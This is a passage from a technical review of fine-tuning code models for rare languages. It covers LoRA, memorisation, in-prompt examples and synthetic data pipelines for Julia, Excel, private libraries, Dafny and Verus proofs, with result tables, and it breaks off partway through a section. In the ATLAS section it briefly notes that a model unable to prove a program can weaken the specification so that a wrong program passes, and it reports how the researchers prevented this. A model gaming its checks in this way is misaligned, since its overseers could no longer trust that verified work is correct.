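They used four models with between 125 million and 13 billion weights, and two tasks: writing code from a description and repairing faulty code. For each experiment, they removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data, chosen in one of three ways:

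- By length, taking the shortest programs, the longest, or a band somewhere in the middle.
- By syntax, taking every program that contained a certain language element, such as the value "true".
- By meaning, using another model to sort the programs into 35 clusters and taking one cluster.

They then fine-tuned a model on the rest and tested it only on programs of the kind they had removed. In another run, they put back half of the removed examples, about 1.5% of the dataset. The table shows how well CodeT5+, a model with 770 million weights, wrote code from a description. Each score is a percentage of what the same model achieved when fine-tuned on the full dataset.

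| What the researchers hid | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning, half put back | LoRA, half put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs of middling length | 50% | 71% | 76% | 96% |
| The shortest or longest programs | 5% | 26% | 77% | 102% |
| A language element | 48% | 69% | 67% | 79% |
| A cluster of similar programs | 40% | 56% | 66% | 84% |

LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning on the hidden programs in all 20 comparisons across models and tasks, though in several the margin was less than three points. With the complete dataset, the two methods performed about equally well.

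Using a larger model didn't help much. Code Llama, the largest of the four, kept only 24% of its score on the shortest and longest programs, even when fine-tuned with LoRA.

These drops probably overstate the damage, because a program counted as correct only if it matched the reference token for token. Even with the full dataset, CodeT5+ matched the reference for only about 25% of descriptions. A model fine-tuned without "true" might write an equivalent program that doesn't use it and be marked wrong.

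Restoring a few of the missing examples often helped more than using LoRA. When Hajipour and colleagues withheld examples of a language element while fine-tuning CodeT5, an older model, the model kept 16% of its score after full fine-tuning and 35% after LoRA. When they restored half of those examples, the model kept 94% after full fine-tuning.

Early stopping, penalties and LoRA can help a model keep what it learned in pretraining, but they cannot supply a feature of the task that is missing from both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning set. SimSCOOD withheld language elements only from the fine-tuning data, and the pretraining data almost certainly contained many examples of them. When a base model was pretrained on very little text in a niche language, these methods have much less to preserve.

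### What newer studies found about LoRA

More recent comparisons mostly agree that LoRA and full fine-tuning perform equally well on familiar data. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab trained a range of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models and found no difference in loss on small and medium-sized datasets, as long as LoRA's corrections covered all the layers and its learning rate was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning. Covering the MLP layers, which contain most of the weights, was especially important. The lab did not measure correctness or test the models on unfamiliar kinds of task.

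Older comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning may have been unfair to one of them, because the learning rate matters so much. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared the two on classifying unsafe prompts, and the result was inconclusive until the researchers chose a learning rate for each method on validation data. This raised LoRA's score by 1.9 points to 84.5% and lowered full fine-tuning's by 0.6 points to 84.1%. Hajipour and colleagues kept each model's default settings, so some of LoRA's advantage on their hidden programs may have come from the learning rates.

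LoRA and full fine-tuning can produce different models even when their scores are equal. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. The review *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts the model's token probabilities less, while full fine-tuning fits the training data more closely. That fits the SimSCOOD results, but it doesn't show that LoRA is enough for new kinds of task. Ferraz and colleagues trained agents with LoRA, and the agents did far worse on kinds of chores that weren't in their training.

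### When the base model already knows the training set

Fine-tuning can also fail when there are plenty of examples, because the base model has already memorised much of the training set before fine-tuning starts. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* calls this a memorisation barrier. The paper's main dataset, OriGen, has 222,075 examples in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. A few hundred functions in an obscure language are unlikely to cause the same problem, because the base model will have seen little like them.

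To measure prior memorisation, the researchers averaged the loss on the 20% of tokens in each example to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. A low average means the model predicts even the hardest parts well. On OriGen, the base model's scores overlapped heavily with the fine-tuned model's, and both were far from the base model's scores on invented author biographies, which it couldn't have seen.

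This evidence is weaker than it looks. Code follows strict rules, so a model should predict even new code more easily than text about an imaginary novelist's life. Verilog written after the model's training cutoff would have been a better control.

The pruning test is more persuasive. When the researchers removed the most memorised 10% of OriGen before fine-tuning DeepSeek-Coder, a code model with 7 billion weights, pass@1 improved substantially. Borkar and colleagues, by contrast, saw little change in performance when they removed the sequences the model was likely to memorise during fine-tuning. The best share to remove also varied. It was about 20% for another model, CodeLlama, while for DeepSeek-Coder it was 10% at pass@1 and 30% at pass@5. A developer would have to fine-tune several times to find it.

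The researchers therefore kept all the data and added an information bottleneck, which penalises the model for carrying details of an example that don't help it write the program. In information theory, the goal is to minimise I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y). X is the problem, Y the program and Z a compressed version of the problem inside the model, and I(X; Z) measures how much Z reveals about X. Nobody can compute these quantities directly in a large model, so the researchers trained with an approximation:

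L = L(SFT) + α · [ KL( q(z | h(x)) ‖ p(z) ) − β · log p(y | z) ]

Here h(x) is the model's internal representation of the problem at its 20th layer. A small added network, q, turns it into a probability distribution over possible values of z. The KL term measures how far this distribution is from a fixed one, p(z), such as a standard bell curve. If q produced that bell curve for every problem, the penalty would be zero and z would reveal nothing about the problem. The last term rewards the model when it can still predict the right program from z. On OriGen, α was 0.1 and β was 0.02, so most of the loss was ordinary SFT.

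The table shows DeepSeek-Coder's results on two sets of Verilog problems, one written by people and one by language models. "All 10" is the share of problems for which all ten sampled programs were correct.

| DeepSeek-Coder | Human-written: pass@1 | pass@10 | All 10 | Model-written: pass@1 | pass@10 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.6% | 44.2% | 24.4% | 56.5% | 67.1% | 43.7% |
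| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6% | 57.8% | 27.6% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 49.7% |
| With the bottleneck | 52.0% | 55.8% | 48.1% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69.2% |

The bottleneck raised pass@1 by 9.4 points on the human-written problems, but pass@10 was two points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. The model solved about as many problems as before, but much more consistently. That is useful to anyone who asks for only one program, but it isn't evidence that the model learned more Verilog.

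The difference was larger at a sampling temperature of 1.0. On the human-written problems, all five sampled programs were correct 34.2% of the time with the bottleneck and 4.3% of the time without it. Even at a temperature of 0.6, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the model's consistency from 19.0% to 12.9%.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. CodeLlama's pass@1 on the human-written Verilog problems rose from 46.2% to 49.7%. Its published pass@10 scores on those problems are lower than its pass@5 scores, which is impossible, so the published figures must contain a mistake. After training on 111,000 general programming examples, Llama-3-8B's pass@1 on HumanEval was 61.6% with the bottleneck and 56.7% without it.

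Ordinary fine-tuning in these experiments already used LoRA with 5% dropout, so neither LoRA nor dropout had prevented the inconsistency. The researchers objected to pruning because it needs tuning, but the bottleneck's α and β need tuning too.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

A developer can put documentation or worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, since a model can't overfit examples it never trains on. Chargeishvili's short syntax guide for FORM helped even the model that had not been fine-tuned.

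Ferraz and colleagues tested this more systematically with their household chores. They trained models on some kinds of chore and tested them on others, so a model might learn to clean objects and then have to heat one. For each test chore, a search tool found two recorded attempts at similar chores, mostly by a scripted expert, and added them to the prompt. These are the success rates for Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion weights:

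| Method | Chores like those in training | New kinds of chore |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no examples | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 54.8% | 47.5% |
| LoRA | 98.6% | 34.4% |
| LoRA, then examples in the prompt | 97.3% | 67.2% |
| LoRA, with examples in the prompt during training too | 97.3% | 88.5% |

After LoRA training, the model almost solved the familiar chores, but on new ones it did worse than the untrained model with examples in its prompt. The best method was LoRA training with examples in every prompt. This seems to have taught the model how to use examples, which helped it with chores it had never practised. Three other models showed the same pattern on the chores, but the gains on the science tasks were smaller, and one model didn't improve on them at all.

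Extra examples can also lower performance. On the harder science tasks, the success rate of the model without fine-tuning fell from 18% with one retrieved attempt to 13% with four. Longer prompts cost more each time someone uses the model, whereas fine-tuning is mostly a one-off expense.

The combined method still performed well with only five recorded attempts for each new kind of chore, which is encouraging for anyone who can write only a few examples. But the examples had to cover the new kinds of chore, so somebody still had to produce them. Without fine-tuning, Ministral 3 had a 48.1% success rate on the new kinds when the search tool could choose from attempts at every kind, and 11.5% when it could choose only from the kinds in the training set.

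## How is synthetic training data made and checked?

Developers who need more examples than they can write often use a model or program to generate synthetic data, usually from a few human-written examples. But models make the most mistakes in the languages that most need extra data, so much of the work is finding the bad examples.

### One function, from seed to training example

Nearly all the methods use a version of the same loop. Suppose a developer wants more Julia examples and has already written one to use as the seed, a function that returns the largest number in a list.

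The developer gives the seed to a teacher model and asks for a related problem with a solution and tests. A student model later trains on the results, though some developers use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher generates a problem that calls for a function, second_largest, to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. It also writes two tests, which check that the function returns 7 for [4, 9, 7] and 2 for [5, 5, 2].

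A script then runs the solution against the tests. If the solution fails, the script sends the error message back to the teacher and asks for a correction, up to some fixed number of tries. This teacher knows Python much better than Julia, so it needs three:

| Attempt | Body of the function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sort(set(xs))[-2]` | Error: `set` is not defined |
| 2 | `sort(unique(xs))[-2]` | Error: the list has no position −2 |
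| 3 | `sort(unique(xs))[end-1]` | Passes both tests |

In Python, `set` removes repeated values and `-2` counts back from the end of the list. Julia uses `unique` and `end-1` instead.

The second test is the useful one because a solution without `unique` would pass the first but return 5 for [5, 5, 2]. However, the teacher wrote both the function and the tests, so it could make the same mistake in each. If it had failed to account for repeated values, it might have written 5 as the expected answer, and the wrong function would have passed.

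Later, the teacher writes runner_up, which finds the second-best score in a game. Its code is identical to that of second_largest apart from the names. A script that replaces every name with a placeholder before comparing functions will detect the duplicate and remove one of the two. The same script should also compare the new functions with the held-out set. If a held-out problem is to find the second-highest temperature of the week, second_largest must be removed too.

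Finally, the student trains on the examples that remain. The two failed attempts can also become examples, bringing the total from this seed to three. For each failed attempt, the student sees the broken function and its error message and has to write the corrected version.

### Choosing the baseline

A developer might fine-tune a model on 200 hand-written functions and 5,000 synthetic ones. Comparing the result with the same model before fine-tuning measures the effect of all the examples together. Isolating the effect of the synthetic ones requires a comparison with the same model fine-tuned on only the 200 hand-written functions. Many studies report only the first comparison, sometimes because there was no original set to train on. A large gain in that comparison may come mostly from learning syntax and format, which a few hundred ordinary examples might teach equally well.

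### Translating programs from Python

Synthetic training data for one programming language can start from functions in another that has plenty of public code. MultiPL-T, a method that Federico Cassano and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from Python functions that have descriptions. A model writes tests for each function, and the researchers discard functions whose tests fail or exercise too little of the code. A model then translates each remaining function into another language, such as Julia, Lua, OCaml, R or Racket.

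A small conventional program, not the model, translates the tests. It can use fixed rules because a test such as "second_largest([4, 9, 7]) equals 7" contains only a function call and simple values. The translated function must then pass tests written for the Python original, so the model's mistakes about Julia can't also get into the expected answers. If the Python function doesn't do what its description says, though, the translation will copy the fault.

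The method produced tens of thousands of checked examples. Models fine-tuned on them outperformed other fine-tuned versions of the same base models. They also did better than models simply trained longer on the existing code in each language, a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of synthesis. The test problems were translations of HumanEval, and the researchers could look for them in the main base model's pretraining data because that data was public.

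### Splitting verified programs into smaller tasks

Translation is harder when the target language also requires a proof. In Dafny, a programmer writes a specification of what the code must do, and a verifier tries to prove that the code does it. The verifier often needs hints, such as assertions or loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it.

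In *ATLAS*, Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) started from 12,800 programming-contest problems with Python solutions and tests. A model wrote a Dafny specification for each problem, then the code and the proof hints.

A model that fails to prove a program correct can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. If the specification of second_largest requires only that the result appear somewhere in the list, a program that returns the first number will pass. Bakšys and colleagues therefore set the specification before the model wrote the code, and later attempts could add guarantees but not remove any.

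They also tested the specifications themselves. For the list [4, 9, 7], a good specification must accept the answer 7 and reject a wrong answer such as 9. The weak specification accepts both. When the verifier found a problem like this, a judge model used the result to guide the next attempt.

The process produced 2,751 verified programs. The reported success rate fell from 47% for easy problems to about 20% for the hardest, so the dataset leans towards easy ones. The researchers then turned the programs and the failed attempts into 19,385 training examples:

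| What the student has to do | Examples |
|---|---|
| Write a specification from a description | 5,225 |
| Correct code that failed | 4,562 |
| Write the program from a description | 2,751 |
| Write the code for a given specification | 2,751 |
| Correct a specification that failed | 2,353 |
| Restore missing proof hints | 1,743 |

About 1,000 of the programs needed no proof hints, so they gave no examples of the last task.

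Bakšys and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and tested it on DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their proof hints removed. With ten attempts per program, the score rose from 32.4% to 56.9%. But 26.9% of the programs pass without any hints, so the base model added about 5.5 points and the fine-tuned model about 30.

On DafnySynthesis, where the model writes the whole program, the score with five attempts rose from 15.8% to 65.8%. A program counts as correct if it verifies and its specification isn't trivial, so some fairly weak specifications would pass.

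Both comparisons are with the untrained model. The test programs come from different collections than the training problems. However, DafnySynthesis consists of basic Python exercises adapted for Dafny, and some of these may resemble the easier contest problems. DafnySynthesis also has 50 tasks intended for training, and fine-tuning on those alone would have shown how much a small hand-made dataset could help.

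In the study, leaving out the tests of the specifications lowered the DafnySynthesis score from 65.8% to 58.4%, and leaving out the test cases lowered it to 59.6%. On DafnyBench, where the specification is already given, leaving out either made almost no difference.

Extra attempts barely helped the fine-tuned Qwen model on DafnyBench. It solved 55.8% with one attempt and 56.9% with ten, while Claude 3 Opus, an older general model, went from 53.8% to 67.8%. This looks like the loss of variety that over-trained models showed on mathematics questions, but Qwen also gained little from extra attempts before fine-tuning.

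### Breaking correct programs on purpose

ATLAS collects its repair examples from the mistakes a model makes when it is run. *Learning from Mutants* (King and Koutavas, November 2026) describes a way to generate the mistakes with a program instead. The method breaks a correct loop invariant and trains the student model to repair it.

For example, a loop might go through a list while idx counts the items it has processed. A correct invariant is that idx is at least 0 and at most the length of the list. One kind of edit changes "at most" to "less than". The invariant is then false after the last pass, when idx equals the length, so the verifier reports an error. The student is given the program, the broken invariant and the error message, and has to write the original invariant.

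King and Koutavas sampled 1,600 verified synthetic programs from a collection that Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) describe in *FORMAL DISCO*. They defined 26 kinds of edit and discarded any altered program that still passed the verifier. They could also edit the same invariant several times, which produced mistakes further from the correct answer.

The table shows how many of 472 DafnyBench programs Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, could complete after training on different data. All 472 programs have loops and can't pass the verifier without invariants. In the last column, the model had up to five attempts at each method in a program and could read the verifier's error messages between attempts.

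| Training data | One attempt | Up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 16.5% |
| Invariant removed (3,000 examples) | 44.3% | 45.6% |
| One edit (6,000) | 36.7% | 39.8% |
| Two edits (6,000) | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Four edits (6,000) | 44.7% | 46.2% |
| All of the above (21,000) | 48.1% | 50.4% |

The study's headline result is a sixfold improvement over the untrained model, from 8.1% to 50.8%, but that result also relied on a larger LoRA adapter. The second row is a more useful comparison. Removing the invariants from the same 1,600 programs and training the student to write them raised its score to 44.3%. Ordinary examples therefore accounted for about 36 of the 40 points between the first row and the last, and the broken ones added about 4.

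Even the 4-point gain is uncertain, because it was statistically significant with up to five attempts but not with one. King and Koutavas also note that one pass over the combined data took about seven times as many training steps as a pass over the 3,000 ordinary examples, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

Their check for copies is better than most. After removing comments and invariants, they compared every test program with every training program by their shared five-token sequences. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.12, so the student had not seen the test programs, at least during fine-tuning. The full dataset also raised Qwen3.5-4B from 9.3% to 53.6%, but there is no result for that model trained on ordinary examples alone.

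### Writing examples from documentation

Even a language with no public programs usually has a manual, which can be used to generate training data. McKenna and colleagues collected Microsoft's documentation for the 100 of Excel's 505 functions that appeared most often in a sample of public spreadsheets. For each function, GPT-4o chose a suitable table from ten random Wikipedia tables. It then wrote a question, an explanation and a formula for each of the function's arguments, including the optional ones.

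GPT-4o correctly answered only 58% of a set of questions about tables when it had to use Excel formulas. So the researchers had it solve each of its own questions again in Python and kept the example only if the two answers matched, which happened about half the time. This catches mistakes in Excel but not a misunderstanding of the question, which could lead to the same wrong answer in both languages.

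McKenna and colleagues measured how much the Python comparison helped. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, scored 47.0% on new table questions before fine-tuning. It scored 52.1% after training on 6,440 examples whose formulas had only been checked to run, and 54.9% after training on 6,440 that had also passed the Python comparison. Most of the gain therefore came without the comparison, which added 2.8 points.

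The examples in the documentation are the closest thing here to a small original dataset. When the researchers rewrote them as questions and answers and trained on them, the 14-billion-weight model stayed at 47.0% and the 3-billion-weight version stayed at 15.3%. The smaller version reached 28.6% when trained on the synthetic examples. This is good evidence for synthesis, although the synthetic set was presumably much larger. One of the eight models, CodeLlama with 7 billion weights, did better with the documentation examples than with the synthetic ones.

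The test questions were new, but most of the functions in them were familiar because the training set covered the 100 most common ones. On a second test, with financial tables, the 14-billion-weight model improved only from 14.4% to 14.6%.

Fine-tuning taught the model Excel, but it also taught a preference for simple formulas because each training example demonstrated a single function. The share of the smaller model's formulas that used only one function rose from 44% to 64%. In a sample of 100 answers, it misread the table 13 times instead of 35 and made one syntax error instead of nine, but it planned the solution wrongly 33 times instead of 25.

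### Learning a private library

Companies often want a model to use an internal library that has documentation but few usage examples. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with two recent public Python libraries, ndonnx and numba-cuda. When given a function's name and asked for its exact list of arguments, the models were right at most 7% of the time.

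In a first attempt using simple prompting, the large model DeepSeek-V3 received all the documentation for the ndonnx library and wrote 200 examples. Nearly half had obvious errors when run, and 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions, while the hand-written test tasks needed between four and seven on average.

PriCoder generates examples in two rounds. In the first, a model writes examples from one to five functions, chosen with a preference for those that few examples have covered. In the second, it merges two or three accepted examples into a harder one. Every example must parse, pass tests that the model generates, and pass a review in which a model checks whether the solution fits the request.

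Running the tests removed the most examples. Of the examples that parsed, 15% to 44% passed, depending on the model. DeepSeek-Coder had the lowest success rate, with about one candidate in eight kept overall, so a set of 20,000 examples would need about 160,000 candidates. Generating such a set took 15 to 27 hours on eight graphics processors. When the researchers inspected samples by hand, 99 of 100 accepted examples were valid. Of 100 examples the reviewing model had rejected, 14 were also valid, so it had been too strict.

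The table shows pass@1 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after training on different data. The last four rows use the same number of examples for each library.

| Training data | ndonnx | numba-cuda |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 16.0% |
| The library's source code | 19.8% | 2.4% |
| PriCoder examples for the other library | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Examples requested directly, no checks | 33.0% | 17.9% |
| Examples built up in rounds, no checks | 43.9% | 28.5% |
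| Examples requested directly, with checks | 44.9% | 32.6% |
| Built up in rounds, with checks | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Neither library had a human-written training set, so there is no baseline that isolates the effect of synthesis. The rows with equal amounts of data are a reasonable substitute for judging the method, and they suggest that checking the examples and varying them each contribute. Training on examples for the other library didn't help, so the gains can't come only from learning the task format.

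Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the training data overlapped with the test tasks. At most 1.2% of the training examples used exactly the same functions as some test task. When they removed the training examples most similar to the test tasks, Qwen scored 46.6% on ndonnx, compared with 46.8% when they removed the same number at random. The test tasks were therefore new, although the training data covered every function in the ndonnx library.

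Putting documentation in the prompt can work better than fine-tuning. When given the documentation for exactly the functions it needed, the Qwen model without fine-tuning scored 52.6% on ndonnx, better than the fine-tuned model without documentation, but only 25.0% on numba-cuda. Combining fine-tuning with documentation raised the scores to 56.4% on ndonnx and 38.2% on numba-cuda. In practice, a search tool has to find the right pages first, and the tools the researchers tried found less than a quarter of the required functions.

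### Using the structure of a codebase

PriCoder's two rounds combine functions without information about whether they belong together. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs*, got this information from the code. A program analyses the codebase and builds a graph. Its nodes are files, classes and functions, and its links are relations such as one function calling another.

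They generated three kinds of example. The first is a question about a single link, and some of the links are invented so that the student learns to reject them. For the second, a model writes exam questions about groups of functions that appear together in the codebase's own tests, because the maintainers had a reason to use those functions together. A script checks that every function in the answer exists and receives the right number of arguments. The third kind is a small programming task made from the tests, kept only if the solution compiles and passes.

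The student read the codebase's source files before it trained on these examples. Ou and colleagues tested the method on four codebases created in March 2025 or later, three in C++ and one in Python, with 60 to 64 tasks each. Qwen3-14B solved 38.5% of the tasks on average. After training on equal amounts of data from two earlier synthesis methods, it solved 12.4% with OSS-Instruct and 31.3% with COTTON. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model from 2025, solved 21.4% with retrieved code in its prompt.

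These comparisons show that the choice of synthesis method matters. They don't show how well a model would have done with a few hundred human-written examples, and they include no score for the untrained Qwen model. The closest available baseline is a version trained first on the source code and then only on general data. It solved 10.5% of the tasks for LEANN, the Python codebase, and less than 1% for two of the C++ codebases. PriCoder's results with source code were also poor, so a library's source code seems to teach a model little about how to use the library.

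Removing the exam questions lowered the LEANN score the most, from 55.2% to 25.5%. Keeping the questions but not checking them or their reference answers lowered it to 39.1%. The test tasks were new, but the researchers built them from the codebase's public functions, which also appear in the training data.

### Writing examples where the model fails

With all these methods, developers choose what to generate before they know which kinds of problems the student gets wrong. They could instead fine-tune the student on the original set, test it on validation problems, and generate more examples like the ones it fails.

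Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, automated this for a small student model, Llama 3.2 1B. A larger model wrote down a likely cause for each of 50 mistakes the student made on the validation set. The researchers grouped similar causes, and the larger model turned each group into an instruction for writing new examples, which it applied to examples from the training set. It also wrote examples based on the student's mistakes on the training set. A third model scored the results and sent poor batches back. The synthetic examples made the original set 50% larger.

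The student never trained on the validation problems, but they shaped its training data, so Song and colleagues scored it on a separate test set. They compared it with a model fine-tuned on the original examples alone, which is the baseline that isolates synthesis:

| Test | 300 original examples | With targeted examples | 1,000 original examples | With targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam questions | 47.3% | 50.8% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
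| GSM8K (mathematics) | 23.4% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 30.3% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 24.6% | 32.6% | 24.2% | 51.2% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 60.6% | 63.2% | 60.4% | 63.6% |
| HumanEval (code) | 9.4% | 12.5% | – | – |

The study reports that 1,000 examples improved scores by an average of 32% relative to each starting score. Almost all of that comes from HellaSwag, where the model had been doing no better than guessing among four options. The other three tests improved by about 5% on average. Two simpler synthesis methods also raised the HellaSwag score, to 45% and 47%, so targeting explains only part of the improvement there.

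The code result is very weak evidence. The scores are consistent with a test of 32 problems, of which the model solved three before and four after. One of the simpler methods solved six.

It's also unclear how much the validation mistakes contributed. When Song and colleagues left them out and kept the rest of the system, the score fell by 3.8 points on HellaSwag but only 0.3 on the science questions. Targeting the student's mistakes makes sense for a niche programming language, where a developer can see from the error messages which features the student gets wrong, but this study offers little evidence about code.

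### Letting models invent the programs

A teacher model that invents its own problems tends to repeat the same few themes. Poesia and colleagues noticed this when they built Formal Disco, which they presented in July 2026. The system generates verified programs without targeting any particular test, and it uses random text from outside the model to vary the themes.

Formal Disco divides the loop among three kinds of language model workers. An initiator reads the introductory file of a random open-source project and a piece of the programming language's documentation, then tries to write a small verified program on a related theme. The file for a music player might lead to a program that proves a playlist never contains the same song twice. If the program fails, a fixer reads the error messages and tries to correct it. Once the program works, an extender adds to it, so programs can become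 complicated even though the initiator starts with something simple.

The researchers also wanted to measure variety. They chose a feature of programs, such as how deeply the loops are nested, and calculated its entropy over the dataset:

H = −Σᵥ P(v) · log P(v)

Here P(v) is the share of programs in which the feature has the value v. Take four programs with nesting depths of 0, 0, 1 and 2. The shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and with logarithms to base 2 the entropy is 1.5 bits. The entropy would be zero if all four programs had no loops. It would also be zero for a million copies of one program, so the number of examples alone is a poor measure of a dataset. Poesia and colleagues then trained the workers on the programs that raised the entropy most, which made later rounds more varied.

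Increasing the entropy of a dataset's features helps address the problem of rare features, which small hand-crafted datasets often miss. If 0.5% of programs use a feature, the entropy of whether a program uses it is about 0.05 bits, and raising the share to 10% increases the entropy to 0.47 bits. But entropy is highest when exactly half the programs use the feature, however rare it is in real code. A student model trained on such a dataset might start using the feature where it isn't needed.

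The published datasets contain more than 100,000 programs in Dafny, Frama-C (for verifying C) and Verus (for verifying Rust), though VeruSyn's collection of Verus programs is far larger. DafnyBench, the largest earlier public collection of Dafny programs, has fewer than 800. Training on the new data substantially improved Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at verifying human-written programs, and in some cases made it competitive with Claude 4.5 Opus.

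That improvement is relative to the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't separate the effect of the workers and the entropy measure from the effect of training on any verified programs. King and Koutavas's experiment suggests the second effect could be large. They took 1,600 programs from this collection at random, and training on 3,000 plain examples made from them raised a small model from 8.1% to 44.3%.

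## What happened when training data for Rust proofs grew from hundreds of programs to millions?

Between 2024 and 2026, three teams built synthetic training sets for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs written in Rust. The sets held 247, about 10,000 and 6.9 million verified programs. The team that built the largest set then fine-tuned a separate copy of the same base model on each set and gave every copy the same tests. The copy trained on the largest set did much better than the others, but the size of that set explained little of its result on the hardest problems.

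### How Verus checks a function

In Verus, a programmer writes a specification alongside each Rust function. The `requires` clause lists what must be true of the inputs, and the `ensures` clause what must then be true of the result. Verus translates the code and specification into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, which tries to prove that the `ensures` conditions hold for every permitted input.

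Chen, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Proof Generation for Rust Code via Self-Evolution*, use binary search as an example. The function takes a sorted list `v` and a number `k`, and returns the position of `k` in the list. The specification requires the list to be sorted and to contain `k`. It ensures that the returned position is inside the list and that the number there is `k`. The code keeps two markers, `i1` and `i2`, at either end of the stretch it still has to search. A search for 7 in [2, 5, 7, 9] goes like this:

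| Pass | i1 | i2 | Middle position | Number there | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 is less than 7, so i1 moves to 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 is not less than 7, so i2 moves to 2 |
| End | 2 | 2 | – | – | The markers meet, and the function returns 2 |

A person can see that the 7 always lies between the markers. The solver can't, because it reasons about one arbitrary pass through the loop and keeps only the facts that the programmer has declared as loop invariants. So the programmer has to add a hint:

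`exists|i: int| i1 <= i <= i2 && k == v[i]`

In words, the list holds `k` at some position `i` between the markers. Without this line, Verus reports three errors. It can't prove that the returned position is correct. It also can't rule out that `i2 - i1` drops below zero, since nothing else establishes that `i1` never passes `i2`.

Harder proofs need other kinds of hints. The most important is the lemma, a statement that the programmer proves once and then cites in other proofs.

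### Why there was so little to train on

In 2024, Chen and colleagues counted fewer than 500 Rust files on GitHub that Verus had verified, and noted that experts had needed many months to write a couple of thousand lines of proof. For *VeruSAGE-Bench*, Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) took the functions that needed a real proof from eight open-source systems, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a key-value store, and turned them into 849 stand-alone tasks. According to *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026), those eight are almost all the open-source systems verified with Verus, and they total less than 200,000 lines of code.

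Proofs about real systems also look very different from proofs about textbook algorithms. Yang and colleagues compared their tasks with VerusBench, a set of 150 small programs of the binary-search kind:

| Average per task | VerusBench | VeruSAGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of specification | 8 | 498 |
| Lines of proof | 11 | 54 |
| Share of the proof that is loop invariants | 64% | under 2% |
| Loops | 1.6 | 0.08 |
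| Helper lemmas | 0.07 | 2.6 |

Most functions in the real systems have no loop. Their proofs are often about relationships among many pieces of state, and the people who wrote the proofs split them into lemmas.

### 247 programs translated from Dafny

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) started from Dafny, which is older than Verus and has more verified code. It used a Llama model with 70 billion weights to translate 562 programs from DafnyBench into Verus, with 256 attempts per program. If no attempt passed, a search procedure picked the most promising failures, based on how many functions Verus accepted and how many errors it reported, and the model tried to repair them over several rounds. Successful translations joined a pool of examples for later prompts, so the model could translate harder programs as the pool grew. It translated 247 of the 562 programs.

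Aggarwal and colleagues put a random selection of these programs in the prompt rather than fine-tuning a model on them. On 85 verified functions adapted from HumanEval, this raised the Llama model's score from 11.8% to 27.1% with 256 attempts, and the repair search brought it to 32.9%. The later team fine-tuned on the AlphaVerus programs, which were not designed for that purpose.

### About 10,000 programs from exercises and contests

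Chen and colleagues' pipeline, SAFE, began with 45,395 small functions from collections of programming exercises and contest solutions, none with a specification or a proof. GPT-4o rewrote them to avoid the parts of Rust that Verus doesn't support, after which 21,398 remained.

Each function then needed a specification. As with the Dafny specifications in ATLAS, one that accepts wrong answers is of little use for training, because its proof is too easy. The researchers therefore scored every specification S on two measures:

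Correctness(S) = share of real test cases that S accepts

Completeness(S) = share of altered test cases that S rejects

A specification for binary search might require only that the result be a position inside the list. In the search for 7 above, it would accept the right answer, 2, but also an altered answer such as 1, so it would score well on correctness and badly on completeness. SAFE kept specifications that scored at least 80% on correctness and 60% on completeness. With the usual five real and twenty altered cases, a specification had to accept at least four of the real ones and reject at least twelve of the altered ones. SAFE set the completeness threshold low because the early models couldn't yet prove anything more demanding.

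GPT-4o ran continuously for a month and produced proofs for 3,673 of these functions. The researchers fine-tuned an open model with 33 billion weights on those proofs, had it attempt the remaining functions, and repeated the process with the new successes. The total rose to 8,368 and then 9,706. They also kept 10,486 failed proofs as training examples for repair, each paired with its error messages and a later correct version.

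When the researchers replaced the filtered specifications in the last round with an equally large random sample of all the specifications the models had written, single-attempt accuracy on VerusBench fell from 43.2% to 30.2%.

### 6.9 million programs that a model made up

A pipeline like SAFE cannot verify more functions than it started with. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* describes VeruSyn, which removes that limit by having a model write new programs as well.

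The team first fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the SAFE data, where each prompt contained instructions followed by a Rust program to prove. Then, in a step the team calls self-synthesis, it gave the model only the instructions, and the model wrote its own program followed by the same program with a proof. The model eventually started to repeat itself, so the team stopped once 95% of the latest 500 programs were near-copies of earlier ones.

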